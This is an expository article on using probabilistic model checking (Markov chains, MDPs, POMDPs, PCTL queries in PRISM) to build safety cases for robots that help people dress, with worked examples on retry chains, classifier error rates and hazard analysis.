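# Probabilistic model checking as a safety-assurance method for robots that physically assist people

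## Assistive robots, safety assurance and probabilistic models

Physically assistive robots help people with everyday tasks by touching them or working within their reach, for example by dressing them, handing them objects or lifting them out of bed. Their intended users are mostly older people and people with disabilities. Anyone who wants to use such a robot has to give reasons for thinking it is safe enough, and probabilistic model checking can provide some of them. This method automatically calculates the probability, or expected cost, of a formally stated event, such as "the robot gives up before the sleeve is on", in a probabilistic model of the system.

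Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the earliest work on the method to the 1980s, when the main aim was to establish that randomised algorithms were correct. Its application to robots that work among people is more recent, and it is difficult because a human arm inside a sleeve is much harder to model than a computer program.

### A robot, a person and a coat

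One example of a physically assistive robot is an arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, cite a 2016 US study in which 92% of nursing-facility residents and at-home care recipients needed a caregiver's help to dress.

*Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical sequence for putting on a jacket. The person agrees by voice to start, the robot finds the garment, grasps it, holds it in position and draws it onto the body, and the person confirms by voice when it is done. The middle of this sequence is difficult with a coat because the first sleeve restricts what the robot can do with the second. *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han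 and Wang, 2026) reports using two robot arms to put coats on a dummy and then on people. The robot puts on the first sleeve, uses its pull to bring the person's arms closer together, and then puts on the second. Some wearers let the cloth guide them and others reach for the sleeve, so the system also has to predict which the wearer will do.

Robot-assisted dressing can go wrong in several ways. The camera cannot see an elbow under the cloth, and Hao and colleagues point out that a small change in the elbow's angle can snag the garment without any visible sign. If the robot keeps pulling, the person feels the pull in the shoulder. The person may also lose their balance, or move suddenly because of an itch or a tired arm. If a visitor steps in front of the camera, the robot loses track of the arm.

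Robots that physically assist people have to touch them, so they cannot rely on the usual factory safeguards of keeping the machine away from the worker or stopping it on contact. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues warn that an emergency stop could itself harm someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to keep upright. For example, a person with one arm in a sleeve cannot simply step back if the gripper stops while holding the collar.

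Designers therefore limit contact instead of forbidding it. In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a robot to dress people who were moving their arms. They capped the force at the robot's tool at 120 newtons, roughly the weight of a 12-kilogram load, and also capped the momentum of the joints. They ended a trial if the garment touched the body in an invalid way or the robot stalled for more than five seconds. Limits like these reduce the risk, but how much a given force hurts depends on where it acts and for how long, and presumably on how frail the wearer is.

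### Safety assurance, and what testing misses

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, in a form that other people can inspect. It usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the coat robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for helping seated adults into a coat in a care home, with a member of staff within call. Narrower claims would support this one, for instance that the robot detects a snag before the pull becomes painful, and each would need its own evidence. The stated use matters because evidence from seated adults does little to show that the robot is safe for someone standing on a weak leg.

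Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of specialists, that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Their reasons include physical surroundings that nobody can fully predict and components whose inner workings are opaque.

Testing is the obvious place to start, and Hao and colleagues ran 264 robot-assisted dressing trials with 12 participants. But if a dangerous kind of snag happened once in every 1,000 dressings, there would be about a three in four chance that it never appeared in 264 trials. Someone who used the robot twice a day would encounter it roughly every 16 months, and a care home with 40 such residents would see it about every two weeks.

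More trials would help with that only up to a point, because experimenters cannot ethically provoke the worst events with frail people and so tend to test with those least likely to be harmed. The eight people who supplied real-world training data for Hao and colleagues were aged 21 to 29. Averages also depend on which movements the experimenters choose. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, the sleeve covered the whole arm when participants waved, but only half of it when they reached out to receive an object.

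### Models that software can check

Model checking automatically and exhaustively compares a mathematical model with a formally stated property. It covers every sequence of events the model allows, including those that would occur once in a million dressings and are unlikely to appear in trials. Ordinary model checking gives a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether the robot can ever pull while the sleeve is caught. For a robot that helps people put on coats, the answer is almost certainly yes, so it is more useful to ask how often this would happen, which probabilistic model checking can calculate from the model.

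The simplest model is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another that depend only on the current state. In an invented example, the chain might move from "sleeve at the elbow" to "sleeve at the shoulder" with probability 0.95, to "snagged" with probability 0.04 and to "arm lost from view" with probability 0.01. Earlier states can't affect these probabilities, so if people tense up after one snag and another becomes more likely, the modeller has to add separate states for "snagged once already". In a parametric DTMC, some of the probabilities are symbols, such as *p* for the chance of a snag, and the results are formulas instead of numbers, which is useful when nobody has yet measured *p* for the coat and wearer in question.

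A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain by letting an agent choose among actions in some states. For example, once the sleeve has snagged, the robot may ease back, ask the person to straighten the elbow, or stop. The choices can also represent unknown behaviour in the environment, so a modeller can leave the wearer's movements open and look for the worst case. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, such as "after a second snag, stop and call for help".

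A robot often does not know which state it is in. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case, in which the agent sees only part of the state and must act on what it has observed. The robot's belief is the probability it assigns to each hidden state, given its observations so far. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to the elbow being bent under the sleeve, and raise it if the force sensor registers more resistance. Hao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both describe dressing as a POMDP, but they use the description to set up a learning problem. Hao and colleagues' system maps camera and force data directly to a movement without calculating a belief. A model built for checking is usually much coarser, with a short list of states that someone has to choose.

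Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for stating properties such as "abort with probability below 0.1". This property is written `P<0.1 [ F "aborted" ]`, where `F` means "at some point in the future". Replacing the bound with `=?`, as in `P=? [ F "snagged" ]`, gives a query for the probability itself. This is a reachability probability, the probability of ever entering a given set of states.

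PRISM is a widely used probabilistic model checker, and also the name of its modelling language. If stage 2 stands for "sleeve at the elbow", the invented numbers above become a single line:

`[] stage=2 -> 0.95:(stage'=3) + 0.04:(stage'=4) + 0.01:(stage'=5);`

Given a complete model, the tool can check whether a property holds. It can also generate a policy, such as one that maximizes the probability of getting the coat fully on while avoiding hazardous states. Engineers have already used this kind of analysis on safety-critical equipment. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a study that checked two designs of an airbag system against safety standards and identified the precise causes of the violations.

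### Task failure, protective failure, misprediction and injury

A probability means little unless the event it refers to is clear. In the coat task, four events are easy to confuse, and each can happen without the other three.

| Event | In the coat task | How it can happen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure | The coat is not on at the end | The sleeve catches, the robot detects it, eases back and gives up; the person is unharmed |
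| Protective failure | A safeguard does not act when it should | The force limit fails to halt a hard pull, but the sleeve happens to come free |
| Misprediction | The software is wrong about the person's state, intention or next movement | The software places the elbow too low, but the coat is loose and goes on anyway |
| Injury | The person comes to bodily harm | The coat goes on and every safeguard works as specified, but the permitted force bruises thin skin |

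Injuries also vary in severity. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues use a scale that runs from annoyance, through discomfort and bruising, to strains, sprains and incapacity.

The published dressing results mostly measure task performance. Hao and colleagues report that their robot dressed 85% of the length of the participants' arms on average, and Sun and colleagues report a success rate of 89%. Sun and colleagues also asked participants to rate their comfort, which is closer to measuring harm but does not count injuries. Neither the 85% nor the 89% measures safety, and better task performance may even come with lower safety. A robot that keeps pulling when the sleeve snags will get more coats on but hurt more people's shoulders. Stopping at the slightest doubt will make the robot fail more often, and will sometimes leave a person stuck halfway into a coat.

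### Where the robots are in late 2026

Robots that physically handle people are still mostly in laboratories and pilots. In November 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that AIREC, a humanoid care robot from Waseda University and its partners, had moved a "patient" from bed to wheelchair unassisted (*护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？*, 2026). The patient was a 15-kilogram dummy, and the robot's shoulders are too weak for a person of more than about 50 kilograms. The same article describes a Chinese range of care humanoids whose functions include feeding, bathing and dressing, and says that similar products are on trial in care homes. In Japan the care-home operator Charm Care has been experimenting with humanoids since July, according to a company release (APOC Wire, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model*, 2026). Private homes are further behind.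 An Associated Press report, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026), calls helpful, lifelike home robots "still mostly a pipe dream". It follows a New Hampshire pilot of Stretch 4, a wheeled robot that prompts a man with dementia to eat, drink and exercise. The maker, Hello Robot, has also piloted Stretch with people with severe mobility impairments, who control it from a phone. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) describes a consumer humanoid, but its job is to fold laundry, and it still needs help.

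### The evidence and the question to ask of it

Few of these robots are in daily use, so accident data are scarce and a safety case has to draw on other evidence. A mathematical proof establishes what follows from a model. Hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, relies on expert judgement. Some studies use only models to calculate how often a sleeve would snag or the robot would misread its user. Simulations and physical trials give more direct evidence of how the robot behaves, and statistical estimation provides probabilities with a stated margin of error.

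Simulations and physical tests do not always agree. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on a robotic gripper for space debris in which requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. Cloth on a moving arm is no easier to simulate. The same question of how much the evidence shows about the real robot applies to a proof, an expert's list of hazards and a run of 264 trials.

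## What a proof about a Markov model establishes

A mathematical proof is the most certain kind of evidence in a safety case for an assistive robot, but also the least direct, because it concerns only a model. Its contribution depends on how the calculation works, whether the robot can choose between actions, and how much of the situation the robot can sense.

### Reachability in a Markov chain

A DTMC consists of a set of states, a starting state and a function P, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. The probability of a sequence of states is the product of its step probabilities. The probability of an event such as "the robot eventually succeeds" is the combined probability of all the sequences in which it happens.

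There may be infinitely many such sequences, so a model checker solves a set of equations instead of adding them up one by one. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching a target state from state s. Then:

- x(s) = 1 if s is a target state
- x(s) = 0 if no sequence of moves leads from s to a target state
- x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′) in every other case, with the sum running over all states s′

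The last equation holds because the chain has no memory. After one step the robot is in some state s′, and its probability from there is x(s′) however it got there. Without the line for zero, the equations can have many solutions, since the equation for a state that only leads back to itself would be x(s) = x(s), which any number satisfies. The software therefore first finds the states whose probability is zero, and the remaining equations then have exactly one solution.

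Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, give a small example of an agent attempting a task. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, fails with probability 0.1 and times out with probability 0.1. After a timeout the agent either tries again or gives up, with probability 0.5 each, and giving up counts as failure. Let x be the probability of eventual success at the start of an attempt, and y the same probability just after a timeout:

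x = 0.8 + 0.1y

y = 0.5x

Substituting the second line into the first gives x = 0.8 + 0.05x, so x = 0.8/0.95, or about 0.842. The probability that the agent times out and retries forever is zero, so it eventually fails with the remaining probability of about 0.158.

Limiting the number of steps changes the result slightly. The agent succeeds on its first step with probability 0.8. It can also time out, return to the start and succeed on its third step, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. The probability of success is therefore 0.84 within three steps and 0.842 within five.

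Similar equations give expected costs. If each step has a cost of 1, the expected number of steps until the task ends, in success or failure, is 1.1/0.95, or about 1.16. The expected number of steps until success is infinite in PRISM, because PRISM defines the expected cost of reaching a target as infinite whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1, and about 16% of runs in this example never succeed.

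### Stating the questions in PCTL

In PCTL, the query `P=? [ F "success" ]` returns 0.842, the probability that the task eventually succeeds, and `P=? [ F<=3 "success" ]` returns 0.84, the probability that it succeeds within three steps. At the start of the task, the property `P>=0.84 [ F "success" ]` is therefore true and `P>=0.85 [ F "success" ]` is false.

In these formulas, the part in brackets describes a single run. `F "success"` holds for a run if one of its states is labelled "success", and `F<=3 "success"` holds if the run reaches such a state within three steps. The `P` operator makes the whole formula a claim about a state. `P>=0.84 [...]` holds in a state if a run starting there satisfies the bracketed part with probability at least 0.84.

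A property that requires only success also counts runs in which the robot hurts the person first. The "until" operator, `U`, can exclude these runs. `P>=0.8 [ !"hurt" U "success" ]` requires that, with probability at least 0.8, the robot succeeds without first passing through a "hurt" state. The model must include "hurt" states for this to work. The retry chain has none, so its 0.842 provides no information about injury.

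A number of steps also can't be read as a number of seconds, because steps vary in duration. A timeout might take half a minute and a failed grasp two seconds, yet each counts as one step. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention the performance and reliability of computer networks among the original motivations for PCTL. A step often corresponds to a fixed amount of time in a network, but seldom does in a coat task. An engineer who needs a deadline in seconds can use one of the timed models that PRISM supports.

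The software can also introduce a small error. Model checkers often solve the equations by value iteration, which starts with zero for every non-target state and applies the equations repeatedly until the values barely change. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, point out that this convergence does not by itself show when the result is close enough to the true value. Because the values rise from zero, stopping too early underestimates the probability of failure. PRISM labels the error of value iteration as "estimated". It also offers interval iteration, which guarantees an error bound, and an exact engine, which returns fractions such as 1/6. A safety case should use interval iteration or the exact engine when the failure probability is near one in a million.

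### Formulas instead of numbers

In a parametric DTMC, the same algebra works with symbols. Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds, *t* the probability that it times out and *r* the probability of a retry after a timeout. Then x = *p* + *tr*x, which gives

x = *p* / (1 − *rt*)

as long as *rt* is less than 1. A parametric model checker derives such formulas automatically. For larger chains they are still ratios of polynomials, though they can run to many pages.

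Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe parametric checking as a form of sensitivity analysis, and the retry chain shows why. With *p* at 0.8 and *t* at 0.1, an agent succeeds with probability 0.8 if it never retries and 0.889 if it always retries, so no retry rule can meet a requirement of 0.9. Raising *p* to 0.81 would meet it exactly, provided the agent always retried. The designers would learn from this to improve the grasp rather than change the retry rule.

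The same symbol can also appear in several transition probabilities. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts parametric chains with interval chains, in which each uncertain probability has a range, and notes that parameters can express dependencies between transitions. If poor lighting makes a good grasp less likely on the first attempt, it does the same on the retry, and using *p* for both probabilities captures this dependency.

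### When the robot has choices

In an MDP the transition function also depends on the action, so P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. The failure probability now depends on the policy. A model checker can compute its highest and lowest values by putting a maximum or a minimum over actions in front of the sum in the reachability equation. Bertrand and colleagues note that for finite MDPs this takes polynomial time, and that some policy that always picks the same action in the same state attains the optimum.

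Suppose the agent in the retry chain chooses what to do after a timeout. If it always gives up, it fails with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If it always retries, it fails with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111. These are the maximum and minimum failure probabilities over all policies. The agent that tosses a coin fails with probability of about 0.158, which is between them.

The maximum failure probability of 0.2 is useful for safety assurance because it is an upper bound for any controller that takes only the modelled actions, even if the programmers made mistakes in it. The minimum of 0.111 is the failure probability of the best controller. It shows that a robot this good is possible, but gives no assurance about a robot that runs another policy. For example, an agent that always gives up fails nearly twice as often.

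Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, distinguish verification, which shows that a property holds under all policies, from synthesis, which finds one policy under which it holds. The notation does not always make the difference obvious. In PRISM, `P<0.15 [ F "failed" ]` on an MDP means that *every* policy keeps the probability below 0.15, which is false here. But when a user combines several objectives in one `multi(...)` query, PRISM by default determines whether *some* policy meets them all. Anyone reading such a result in a safety case has to check which meaning applies.

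How to interpret the minimum and maximum failure probabilities also depends on whose choices the MDP represents. When the choices are only the person's movements, the maximum is the worst case that a safety engineer usually wants. If the robot's actions are also choices in the same MDP, the minimum is badly misleading because it assumes that the person always moves in whatever way best helps the robot avoid failure. Stochastic games, which Calinescu and colleagues include in their list of model types, avoid this by giving the robot and the person separate choices.

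A policy that has been correctly shown to minimize task failure can still cause more harm than an alternative. The agent that always retries makes 1.11 attempts on average, compared with exactly one for the agent that always gives up. If every attempt carries the same small risk of hurting someone, always retrying leads to the fewest task failures but about 11% more injuries.

### Hidden states and a classifier that is sometimes wrong

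An MDP policy can depend on anything in the state, including things a real robot cannot see, such as whether the person is in pain. In an example from PRISM's manual, a variable takes the value 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent has one guess. An agent that can see the variable can guess right with probability 1, but the best policy for one that cannot is always to guess 3, which is right with probability 0.6.

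A POMDP builds this restriction in. It adds a set of observations to the MDP, and a policy has to choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to the robot. Every such policy is also a policy of the fully visible MDP, so the MDP's maximum failure probability is at least as high as the POMDP's and remains a valid upper bound for a robot with poor sensors. If the MDP passes the worst-case check, there is no need to analyse the POMDP. The MDP's minimum failure probability is that of the best controller with perfect sight, so a robot with poor sensors may not be able to achieve it.

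When the worst case is too pessimistic, the analysis has to follow what the robot can infer. Suppose the robot holds a belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. Its new belief b′ comes from Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | a, s′) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum over all the states s the robot might have been in gives the predicted probability that it is now in s′. The factor in front weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in s′. The sign ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

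An invented example with a classifier shows the rule at work. Suppose that a person is fine with the robot's help with probability 0.9, and that a classifier watches the person through a camera. It is right 95% of the time when the person is fine and 90% of the time when they are not. Out of 1,000 readings, the expected numbers are:

| | Reading "fine" | Reading "not fine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
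| Person is fine | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Person is not fine | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The classifier is wrong in 55 of 1,000 readings, or 5.5%. But the error rate is much higher for "not fine" readings, where 45 of 135 (a third) are wrong, than for "fine" readings, where 10 of 865 (about 1.2%) are wrong. The robot's estimated probability that the person is fine therefore rises from 0.9 to 0.988 after a "fine" reading and falls to one third after a "not fine" reading.

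For safety, the ten cases in which the person is not fine but the reading is "fine" matter most. A manufacturer could truthfully report them as 1% of all readings, 1.2% of the "fine" readings, or 10% of the readings taken when something was wrong. The 1.2% depends on who is wearing the coat. If people were not fine 30% of the time instead of 10%, 4.3% of the same classifier's "fine" readings would be wrong.

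A classifier can have a lower overall error rate and still be more dangerous. A second classifier might be right 99% of the time when the person is fine but only 60% of the time when the person is in trouble. It would make 9 + 40 = 49 mispredictions per 1,000 readings, fewer than the first classifier, but would miss four times as many cases of a person in trouble.

### Which questions have an answer

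With two hidden conditions, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and with ten it takes nine numbers. A second "fine" reading would raise the robot's belief from 0.988 to 0.9988, a third would raise it further, and mixed readings would lead to other values, so even this small example can produce infinitely many beliefs. Norman and colleagues show that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, with the same optimal probabilities. The equations for MDPs therefore apply again, but there are now infinitely many of them.

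More computing power would not remove the difficulty. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) recall in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the most basic synthesis question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy avoids the bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold. The problem is worse when the goal is to reach a good state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no algorithm can even approximate the best achievable probability to within one third for every POMDP.

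Minimizing the probability of reaching a bad state is an easier computational problem than maximizing the probability of reaching a good one. Bertrand and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the minimum probability of ever reaching a bad state, in any finite POMDP, to any precision. This is consistent with the undecidability of the threshold question, because an approximation does not always settle which side of a threshold the minimum is on. If the true minimum is 0.0499 and the threshold is 0.05, a close enough approximation settles it. If the true minimum is exactly 0.05, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly higher or lower. This limit matters little in practice, because a robot's safety should not depend on the difference between 0.05 and 0.0500001.

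Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that if any policy keeps the probability of staying safe above a threshold, then one with finite memory does too. A run that stays safe forever almost always reaches a belief from which the robot can stay safe with certainty. The robot can therefore follow the original policy for a large but fixed number of steps, and switch to a simple finite-memory rule as soon as it reaches such a belief. The safe runs that take longer to reach one have only a small total probability.

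Several of the limits matter less for assistive robots than they might seem to. Undecidability concerns runs of unlimited length, but a robot helping someone into a coat finishes or stops within a few minutes. With a fixed number of steps, the questions become decidable but still take a lot of computation. Fijalkow and colleagues classify the problem of whether a policy can achieve a given total reward as PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for problems in that class. Whether some policy avoids the bad states with probability exactly 1 is also decidable, but *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) lists this problem as EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. When a robot is putting a coat on a moving arm, probably no policy achieves this anyway.

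Recent work has also found kinds of POMDP that are easier to analyse. Fijalkow and colleagues show that the best probability of reaching a target can be approximated if the current state, the action and the observation together always determine the next state. A model would qualify if the robot could observe everything except a stiff shoulder that stays stiff throughout the session, but not if the person could become tired or frightened without the robot detecting it. Their algorithm runs in triply exponential time, so for now the result shows only that approximation is possible in principle. In a revealing POMDP, the robot sometimes learns the exact state, as it might if it stopped to ask and always got a reliable answer. For these models, *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an exponential-time method for approximating the probability of reaching a target within a fixed number of steps.

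### Which bound supports a safety claim

In practice, tools compute a lower and an upper bound on the optimum and try to narrow the gap between them. The method that Norman and colleagues built into PRISM first picks a finite grid of beliefs, solves the equations at those points and interpolates between them. The result slightly overstates how well the robot can do. The method then uses the grid solution to construct a specific policy, combines this policy with the POMDP and solves the resulting Markov chain. The true optimum lies between the grid's value and the policy's value.

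For a *minimum* failure probability, the grid therefore gives the lower bound and the actual policy gives the upper bound. Only the upper bound supports a claim of safety. If checking the policy gives a failure probability of 0.03, a robot that runs this policy fails with probability 0.03 in the model, and the minimum cannot be higher than that. A lower bound of 0.01 from the grid means only that no controller can have a failure probability below 0.01. But if a care home will accept no more than 0.005, the designers know from this bound that they need a better sensor, which can save them a lot of pointless work on the controller.

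An example in Norman and colleagues' paper shows how misleading the optimistic bound can be. A robot has to reach a target in a maze of 14 locations and can see only the walls next to it. With a coarse grid of 34 beliefs, the lower bound on the expected number of moves was 4.38, which looks plausible. But the upper bound was infinite, because the policy constructed from that grid sometimes never reached the target. With 501 beliefs, both bounds were 5.31.

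The bounds worked out well for the maze, but they are not guaranteed to meet in general. Norman and colleagues say that nobody can fix the size of the gap in advance and that a slightly finer grid may even widen it, although they cite a proof of convergence in the limit. Fijalkow and colleagues write that the methods in PRISM and Storm, another model checker, are not guaranteed to converge in general. For the maximum probability of reaching a target, they must be right at least about the two bounds together, because bounds that always met would give an algorithm for approximating that probability, and no such algorithm can exist.

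A claim about *all* policies needs the other half of the method, in which the grid gives an upper bound on the maximum failure probability. In both cases, the safe number to use is an upper bound on the failure probability, and an engineer has to work out which half of the calculation produced it.

PRISM also restricts what users can ask about a POMDP. It does not accept step limits such as `F<=3`, so the modeller must build a step counter into the state. More awkwardly, the target must be observable, so an injury that the robot's sensors cannot detect is not permitted as it stands. The modeller can get round this by revealing the injury in a visible final state that the run enters only once the robot can no longer act on the information, much as the guessing example reveals whether the guess was right only after the agent has made it. Revealing the injury earlier would let the modelled robot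 act on information that the real one lacks.

### Checking the policy the robot will run

Most of these difficulties disappear if the designers have already chosen a policy. Suppose the policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory settings and uses the current setting and observation to determine the next action and setting. Each state of the combined system then pairs a POMDP state with a memory setting. The robot has no choices left, so the combined system is an ordinary Markov chain and the equations from the retry example apply. Chakraborty and colleagues note that this check takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the controller.

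For the classifier, one simple policy is to go ahead after a "fine" reading and stop after a "not fine" reading. A policy fails if the robot goes ahead with a person who is not fine. The simple policy has a failure probability of 0.01 and goes ahead in 86.5% of sessions. A more cautious policy takes two readings and goes ahead only if both are "fine". If the errors are independent, its failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and it goes ahead in about 81% of sessions. The minimum failure probability over all policies is zero, which a robot can achieve by always stopping, so a safety case that quoted the minimum would describe a robot that never helps anyone.

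The check is the same wherever the policy comes from. In *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018) had people steer an agent past obstacles in a simulated grid, turned their recorded choices into a policy and checked the resulting Markov chain with PRISM. The policies had no memory but could choose at random, which can partly substitute for memory. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy with neither memory nor randomness reaches the target with probability 2/3. Random choices can bring that probability close to 1, but only a policy with memory can make it exactly 1.

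Chakraborty and colleagues automate a similar loop. A fast planner without guarantees proposes actions for particular histories. A learning algorithm generalises these into a small controller, and a model checker tests the controller against the threshold. If the controller fails, the model checker returns a set of failing runs, and the algorithm searches them for a point where the controller's action differed from the planner's. In their illustration, a robot on a grid has to stay safe with probability above 0.7. Under the first controller, the robot always moved right and drove off the edge. Under the second, which had four memory settings, it moved right three times and then went back and forth between two safe cells, staying safe with probability 0.729. The loop may never finish, because the problem is undecidable, but any controller it returns has passed the check. The prototype solved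 some problems that existing formal tools could not.

All this assumes that the controller takes the model's observations as its input. The dressing policy that Hao and colleagues trained maps camera images and forces directly to movements, and there is no obvious way to combine it with a model that has a dozen states and two possible observations. Someone would first have to summarise the policy's behaviour, and the proof would then apply to that summary rather than to the policy itself.

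### How wrong the sensor model may be

A sensor that performed well in the laboratory may do worse in a dim bedroom or after a year of use. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a fixed policy and compute how far the observation probabilities can drift before the policy falls below a required level of performance. In the classifier example, suppose the one-reading policy must not go ahead with a person who is not fine in more than 2% of sessions. The classifier's accuracy for such people can then drop from 90% to as low as 80%.

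Larger models need an algorithm, and its running time depends on the kind of drift. In one version, the error is the same every time the robot takes the same action and arrives in the same state, as with a badly calibrated camera. In the other, the error can vary with everything that has happened so far, which covers a sensor that fails at the worst possible moment. The second version is more pessimistic, but Kraske and colleagues solve it in polynomial time, whereas their method for the fixed error may take exponential time. They report results for problems with tens of thousands of states. The analysis is therefore practical for a dressing model with few states, and it gives the designers a figure to compare with a camera test.

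Tools for handling uncertain transition probabilities are more developed for MDPs than for POMDPs. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) states that PRISM and Storm can both efficiently compute worst-case optimal policies for MDPs whose transition probabilities are given as intervals. For POMDPs with such intervals, PRISM can build the model but cannot yet check it.

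### The form of the guarantee

Probabilistic model checking can prove that, in model M under policy π, the probability of ever entering a set of states B is at most q. Apart from numerical error, this result is as certain as any other piece of mathematics. A safety case, however, needs a claim about a robot and a person. If M describes them accurately, the robot enters B with probability at most q. The proof establishes this conditional claim, but other evidence has to support the accuracy of M.

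Accurate probabilities are not enough to make the model right. The states in B have to include every situation the safety claim covers, and the robot has to run the same version of π that was modelled. The model also has to include everything relevant, and some omissions make the result look better. If a modeller forgets to specify what happens after the robot loses sight of the arm, PRISM by default prints a warning and lets the model stay in that state forever. A run that stays there never reaches "snagged", so the omission lowers the computed probability of a snag.

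The past must also affect what happens next only through the current state. The two-reading policy's failure probability of 0.001 follows if the classifier's two errors are independent once the person's condition is fixed. Suppose instead that the classifier misses a person in trouble only when the sleeve is covering their face, and that the sleeve is still there for the second reading. The second reading then repeats the first, and the robot goes ahead with a person who is not fine in 1% of sessions instead of 0.1%. A modeller can represent this by adding a hidden state for the covered face, and the model checker will then return 0.01. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies to the robot depends on how the sleeve affects the readings from a real camera.

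## Expert analysis: turning hazards into properties to check

Model checking can prove that a robot enters a set of states B with probability at most q, but the choice of B and q usually comes from experts. They use a hazard analysis to identify which events are bad enough to become failure states, then decide how rare each one must be.

*A Preliminary Study of a Probabilistic Risk-based Approach for Ambient Intelligence Healthcare* (Cicotti and Coronato, 2015) describes one way to build a model from hazards. Its example is a hospital department that gives patients a radioactive agent before a scan. Analysts first list possible failures, such as the agent passing its peak too early because the patient's heart is racing. They draw the events that could follow as trees, turn the trees into an MDP and check it with PRISM. The model has states for the department's rooms, for a patient who is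 somewhere they should not be, and for a patient the system cannot locate. The hazard analysis provides the model's structure, but the paper leaves estimating the transition probabilities to other work.

### A hazard list for a dressing robot

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues based their 2021 safety assessment on Baxter, a two-armed robot meant to help people with shoes, jackets and surgical gowns. They used one method for the robot's errors and another for the user's. One researcher used these methods to look for hazards, and another judged how well the methods had worked.

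For the robot, they drew its sequence of actions as a flowchart with 20 nodes and applied SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). At each node, the analyst considers five guide words and asks what each would mean there. For a step in which the robot draws a sleeve up the arm, the answers might look like this:

| Guide word | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Omission | The robot never pulls, and the person sits waiting with one arm raised |
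| Commission | The robot pulls although the person has not agreed to start |
| Early | The robot pulls before the hand is inside the sleeve |
| Late | The robot pulls after the person has lowered the arm |
| Value | The robot pulls too hard or in the wrong direction |

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues count 105 robot hazards, slightly more than the 100 combinations of node and guide word. The hazards include snagged garments, unclear sensor readings and a robot that talks for too long.

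SHARD covered human behaviour only superficially, so the researchers used STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to examine the user's errors. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works but their interaction is unsafe. The researchers split the dressing task into stages and listed what the user might do wrong in each, then separately listed errors that could happen at any time. This produced 41 hazards. The more serious ones involved people losing their balance or getting tangled in the garment, someone blocking the robot's path or view, and sudden movements or changes of mind.

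The severity ratings depend on which consequence the analyst had in mind. For example, the hazard of a user changing position, perhaps after losing their balance, has a medium rating, the level for bruises and abrasions. The listed consequence is that the robot loses track of the person and the task stops. If the person fell, the injury could be far worse.

### What the methods missed

Delgado Bellamy and colleagues concluded that no existing technique comprehensively covers the risks of physically assistive robots, partly because these robots are in continuous contact with people. The standards they reviewed mostly treat contact as a hazard to avoid, and the one for personal care robots includes exoskeletons but no other physically assistive machines. An analyst using the guide word "value" would ask whether the robot might pull too hard, but the guide word does not help them decide how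 much force is too much for a stiff shoulder. The researchers recommend modelling the contact forces and want standards to treat safe continuous contact as a performance requirement.

They also found that the methods could miss harm that builds up over time. A robot that repeatedly misunderstands its user may only be annoying on any one day, but the user may eventually stop trusting it. Too much help could also make a person dependent. They suggest adding a guide word such as "periodically" and having healthcare experts assess the answers. Their own analysis left out harm to pets and relatives who come within the robot's reach.

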